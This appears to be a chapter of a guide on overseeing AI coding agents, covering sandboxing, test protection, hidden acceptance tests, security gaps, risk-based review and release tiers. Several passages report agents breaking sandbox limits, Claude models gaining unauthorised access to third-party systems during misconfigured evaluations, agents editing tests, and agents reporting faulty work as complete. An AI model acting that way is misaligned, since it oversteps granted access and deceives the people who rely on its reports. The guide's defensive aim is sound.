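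An agent should work on a copy of the project in an isolated environment, often called a sandbox. It should have test data instead of customers' records, credentials that work only on test systems, and network access only to the sites the task requires.

Asking a person to approve each action is a weaker safeguard than a sandbox, which applies the same limits every time. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic also reports that users paid less attention to each request as the number grew.

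Models sometimes go outside their limits, although Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model Anthropic released in November does so less often.

Isolation can also fail because of a set-up mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third-party systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations from the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online. Anthropic found three of the incidents after searching about 141,000 records. That search missed some runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was among them.

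These were security tests, run without the safeguards of the released models, so they don't show what an agent would do on an ordinary coding task. But the same misconfiguration could happen on ordinary tasks too, so before an agent starts, somebody should try to reach the internet and the live systems from inside the sandbox and confirm that both attempts fail.

A sandbox makes some tests less realistic, because the agent has to use stand-ins for services such as the payment service. It also doesn't protect against faults in the agent's code once that code runs with real permissions on real data.

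### Before the agent starts

The specification should include examples with exact answers. For the shop's discount, the owner could settle most of the open questions in a few minutes:

| Order | Amount due | What the example settles |
|---|---|---|
| Goods for 99 | 99.00 | No discount below 100 |
| Goods for 100 | 90.00 | The discount includes an order of exactly 100 |
| Goods for 95, delivery for 5 | 100.00 | Delivery doesn't count towards the 100 |
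| Goods for 105, voucher for 10 | 84.50 | The discount comes first, then the voucher |
| Goods for 100.05 | 90.05 | Half a cent rounds up |

The best evidence for having a person spell out the expected results is a small experiment by Qi and colleagues, in which an agent then wrote far more adequate tests. But examples of expected results can't cover a case that nobody thought of, such as a customer returning part of an order.

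Next, the team needs to protect the existing tests. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that a team can copy. When the agent stops, the benchmark's system takes only the files the agent was allowed to edit, puts them into a fresh copy of the project, rebuilds it and runs the tests there. If the agent has changed a test or the script that runs it, the change has no effect on the result.

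A simpler arrangement is to require a named person to approve any change to a test file, and to report the number of tests next to the pass rate. Some changes to tests are necessary, so a complete ban would block legitimate work. Neither arrangement stops an agent from writing code that fits only the tested inputs, and both preserve any test that was wrong to begin with.

The easiest safeguard on the list is a baseline run, in which the team runs every test on the untouched project and saves the results. If the agent later claims that a failure predates its changes, anyone can check the saved results. Agents on FEATUREARC rarely checked such claims themselves. Running the baseline twice will also expose some flaky tests. When an agent does several tasks in a row, the team should keep the results from before the first task.

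The same run also checks any new acceptance tests. A test for the discount should fail while the shop has no discount. If it already passes, it can't show that the agent added one. Wu and colleagues ran a similar check on every task in their benchmark, requiring a known good solution to pass both sets of hidden tests and an untouched project to fail both.

### After the agent stops

Acceptance tests that the agent hasn't seen are the most direct remedy for tests that repeat the code's mistakes. Someone other than the agent has to write them, or at least decide the expected results, and store them where the agent can't read them. The tests should follow the route a customer takes. In an online shop, for example, they should go through the checkout page and not just call the pricing function.

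Hidden tests lose some of their value each time the team tells the agent about a specific failure, because the agent learns part of what the tests require. The team therefore needs to add new cases. Hidden tests can also be wrong, as OpenAI's audits showed, so when one fails, someone should check the test as well as the code.

Mutation checks apply to the tests that will stay in the project. To save time, a team can plant faults only in the lines the agent changed. It can also plant a fault by hand, which takes a minute for a function as small as the shop's.

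Wu and colleagues checked their tests this way because they had started from an existing collection of security tasks and found that many of its tests inspected the program's text without running it. A solution could sometimes pass by including certain comments. After rewriting the tests, they pasted the lines of the correct fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the new security tests still failed. Even so, a high mutation score doesn't show that new code is right.

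After each task, the team should run the acceptance tests for that task and all earlier ones, and somebody should try the new feature. In BOBA-Bench, agents completed more chains of tasks when told of a failure, even without details. The agent can work on something unrelated during the check, but starting tasks that use the unchecked code is risky.

### Why working code can be insecure

Functional tests check that users can do what they are supposed to do, so they can miss what an attacker could do. Suppose the shop's customers can look up their past orders. A test signs in as a customer, opens order 1001 and finds the right items. But if the page never checks who owns an order, that customer can change the number in the address to 1002 and read a stranger's order. No functional test will fail, because the feature does everything the owner asked for. To catch the fault, a test has to sign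 in as one customer, request another customer's order and check that the request is refused. Nobody will write that test unless somebody has thought of the rule that customers may see only their own orders.

Wu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 150 vulnerabilities from real software and turned each into three tasks of increasing size, from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the project. The 450 specifications described what the code should do but not security requirements. One set of hidden tests checked the functions, and another replayed an attack against the running program.

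Six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 16.4% to 25.1%. In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a file-import feature. It wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but failed all four security tests because its code read the uploaded files with a general-purpose loader that also executes instructions hidden in them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted loader and passed all the functional and security tests.

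The agents did best on memory faults, such as writing past the end of a list, where they produced working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts. The check that prevents these faults goes next to the code that could cause them, and careful programmers include it out of habit. The agents succeeded in 0.7% of attempts when the program could reveal data it should have withheld. Preventing that depends on a policy about who may see what, which the specification didn't contain.

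These figures come from tasks built around known vulnerabilities and selected to favour difficult ones, so they don't mean that three-quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. People had made the same mistakes in the original software, and the study has no comparison group of human programmers working from the same specifications. Some of the researchers work on the Qwen models. One of these models helped to write the tasks and was also tested, though its results were in the middle of the group.

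Adding one sentence that asked for secure code helped three of the four models the researchers tried it on:

| Model | Working and secure | With the reminder | Working, secure or not | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 89.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 73.6% | 70.4% |

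The one-sentence reminder helped a lot for its length, but more than half the tasks still ended with broken or insecure code. It did little for faults that depend on an unstated policy. A reminder that names the risk may help more. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, produced correct and secure code in 61% of tasks without a reminder and 82% with one that named the exact risk, though the sample was small.

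That study also shows that security requirements can conflict with functional tests. Stating the requirements made the model fail six tasks it had passed without them, and in four of those the code was stricter than the tests allowed. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test tried to register with `pass1`. A team that adds security rules therefore has to check its old tests against them.

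Finding and repairing the faults afterwards is no easier. In *SecProbe* (2026), agents received 353 tasks with vulnerable code to repair, and no combination of model and scaffold fully repaired more than 30% of them.

Functional tests never run some of the most sensitive files in a project. *Trust but Verify* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, July 2026) looked at files that control how a project is built and deployed, hold its passwords or run system commands. It examined 4,022 pull requests by agents from the AIDev collection and found at least one "security smell", a pattern that suggests a risk, in 38.9% of the pull requests.

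Most of the smells (82.3%) involved the software supply chain. A typical case is a build script that installs the latest version of a package instead of a specific one. The script works today and passes every test, but if an attacker later takes over the package, the next build will install the attacker's code.

In the poster by Sakib and colleagues, models searched the files for leaked credentials and flagged 294 apparent passwords and keys, of which 74 were genuine. People had introduced about two-thirds of the 74, and agents the rest. Automatic tools or reviewers warned about only 14 of them before the code was merged.

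A smell isn't a proven vulnerability. Models flagged the smells, and in a sample that people labelled, about 91% of the flags were correct and the models found about 78% of the smells. The study didn't compare these changes with ones made without agents, so it can't show that agents make these files riskier. It does show that changes to build scripts, which look like housekeeping, need more scrutiny than their size suggests. Tools that scan for leaked credentials and unpinned packages are cheap and don't depend on someone noticing the problem.

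### Human review scaled to risk

People can't read everything that agents produce, so a team has to decide which changes most need a person. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example, a system called RADAR. Over a year, changes per developer at Meta rose by 51%, mostly because of agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

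An agent's change has to pass three checks to be merged without human review. First, fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code subject to financial-reporting law. A risk model trained on past changes then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Finally, a language model reads the code for signs of danger. If the change fails any check, a person reviews it.

Meta also judges each kind of routine task by its record. To qualify, a task needs 60 days with no production incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people. Each kind of task has a daily limit, and approved changes wait for a while so a person can still stop them. Tasks with "test" in their name don't qualify, because Meta wants people to oversee changes to the tests.

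RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, some of them written by people, and merged 331,720. Developers later reversed the merged changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that these aren't causal estimates. RADAR selects the safest changes, which would have caused fewer incidents under any form of review. The figures do suggest that Meta can recognise low-risk changes, which a system of this kind needs to do.

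A small team can get part of the benefit by listing its sensitive files and requiring a named person to read every change to them. Model reviewers can't reliably tell correct code from incorrect code, so their approval shouldn't replace that person's review.

An automated reviewer can also mislead developers by rejecting a change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) examines how often this happens with insecure pull requests. The commercial tool CodeRabbit blocked 10 of 12 bad changes but named the actual flaw in only 4. In one case, a change let users reach other people's projects, but the reviewer objected to how the page displayed a secret. A developer who fixes only what the reviewer reported will leave the flaw in place and may then get approval. The study's own tool named the real flaw in all 10 of the changes it blocked, but 12 cases are too few to rely on.

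### Gradual release and rollback

Some faults appear only when real customers use the software. Meta, like many companies, first releases a change to a small share of users (a canary release) and watches for errors before releasing it to more users. A feature flag, which lets a team turn a feature off without a new release, makes mistakes faster to undo. These methods are much older than coding agents, and the case for them rests on engineering experience.

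Trials work well for catching crashes and slowdowns, which monitoring detects quickly. A wrong price is harder to catch. Suppose the price is wrong only when an order comes to exactly 100, which happens in one order in 500. A trial with 100 orders has only an 18% chance of including such an order (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). Even then nothing will crash, so the shop would have to compare the amounts it charged with a separate calculation to find the error.

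A fault that appears only under unusual conditions can go unnoticed even after a gradual release is complete. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Microsoft released a faulty fix to the servers in front of Microsoft 365 in July 2026. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months before a certain kind of load made the servers lock up in November. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, so it illustrates the limits of gradual release, not the risks of agents.

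*The Rollback Is the Product* (Paddo, 2026) adds that the worst outages of the past year began with changes to settings, data or automation rather than with a pull request. A team that releases its code gradually but lets an agent change settings everywhere at once is still exposed to a common cause of outages. Rolling back the shop's code also won't recall an email or restore deleted orders, so actions that can't be undone need a check beforehand.

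### What companies report from production

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many faults get through. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a July and August survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software. Of these, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Respondents estimated that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and 79% said they released software no faster than before AI.

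The research firm Coleman Parkes carried out that survey for Undo, a debugging company, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). A second October report came from LocalStack, which sells environments for testing cloud software. Pogorelec's *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (2026) reports that 54% of LocalStack's respondents found more bugs in AI-generated code, and 97% had seen production failures that their test environments couldn't reliably catch. Most respondents (79%) also said their teams gave agents access to cloud systems for development or testing.

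Earlier surveys found much the same. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026) bases the figure in its title on a survey of 500 US engineers and managers. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) found that 78% of technology leaders reported more incidents from AI-generated code, although most rated that code above human work at review. Qodo sells code review and New Relic sells monitoring, so all four sponsors sell remedies for the problems their surveys found.

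The answers are also opinions about causes. A manager may blame AI for an incident without tracing it to a particular change, or may not know that an agent wrote the code. A large company is also likely to have "at least one incident" even if few changes cause one. If only one change in 500 causes an incident, a team that makes 1,200 changes in six months has a 91% chance of at least one (1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰), so a figure of 81% or 89% is compatible with quite reliable agents. The debugging hours have a similar weakness, because developers spent a lot of time debugging before AI too.

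Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. Using two years of data from 22,000 developers, Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* found that output had grown but that bugs, incidents and rework were growing faster. Faros is also a vendor, and paddo points out that neither Faros's data nor New Relic's survey links reviewed changes to later failures. The sources agree that teams are struggling with the volume of new code, but none can show how many incidents agents caused.

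### How many mistakes get through

A team can make its own estimate. Suppose agents make 200 changes a month and 5% are silent misses, which means 10 faulty changes that the agents report as complete. The 5% is a fairly optimistic assumption, since 8.6% of submissions in BOBA-Bench failed the hidden tests. Suppose also that hidden acceptance tests catch 60% of the faulty changes and human review catches 50%.

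If the two checks miss faults independently, the number that escapes both is:

**200 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 a month**

Now suppose they overlap, because the reviewer and the person who wrote the tests tend to think of the same cases. Review still catches 5 of the 10 faulty changes, but the tests have already caught 4 of those. Of the 4 changes that the tests miss, review catches only 1:

**200 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 3 a month**

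Over a year, 36 faults would escape instead of 24, even though the checks appear just as strong. If the checks overlapped completely, review would catch no additional faults and 48 would escape. A month with no escaped faults would be unlikely either way, with a chance of about 13% if the checks are independent and 5% if they overlap as in the second calculation.

The checks can also stop correct changes. If each check wrongly stops 5% of the 190 correct changes, the team will have about 19 false alarms a month, nearly twice the number of real faults.

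To measure how much the two checks overlap, the team can put 20 or 30 of its own past bugs back into copies of the code and see which ones each check finds. If both checks find the same bugs, a different kind of check will help more than a stricter version of either. For the shop, that might be a nightly comparison of the prices charged with the prices in the accounts.

### Three tiers of task

How much an agent may do alone should depend on how much harm a mistake could cause and whether the team could undo it. The size of the change is a poor guide, because a one-character edit, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, can cause customers to be overcharged for months.

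| Tier | Examples from the shop | What the agent may do | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: little harm, easy to undo | Help pages, an internal sales chart, removing unused code | Merge by itself once the automatic checks pass | Limits the number per day and reads a sample |
| Middle: customers would notice, but the team can reverse it | A new search filter, a fix to the layout of the checkout page | Write and test the change, then propose it | Runs the hidden tests, has a person review the change, and releases it gradually |
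| High: serious harm, or no undo | Prices and payments, access to customers' data, deleting records, build and deployment files | Investigate, draft and suggest tests, with no access to live systems | Decides the rules in advance, has an expert read every line, and controls the release |

This division is a matter of judgement, though it resembles Meta's. A few tasks will be hard to place, and a change that touches two tiers belongs in the higher one. Internal tools also need care, because a harmless sales chart moves up a tier once someone uses it to set prices.

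A team can start a kind of task in the middle tier and move it down when its record is good enough. This takes more evidence than people tend to expect, because even if 100 carefully checked changes contain no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The record applies only to the model and scaffold that produced it, so the count should start again when either changes. One serious incident is enough reason to move that kind of task back up while the team finds out which check should have caught it.
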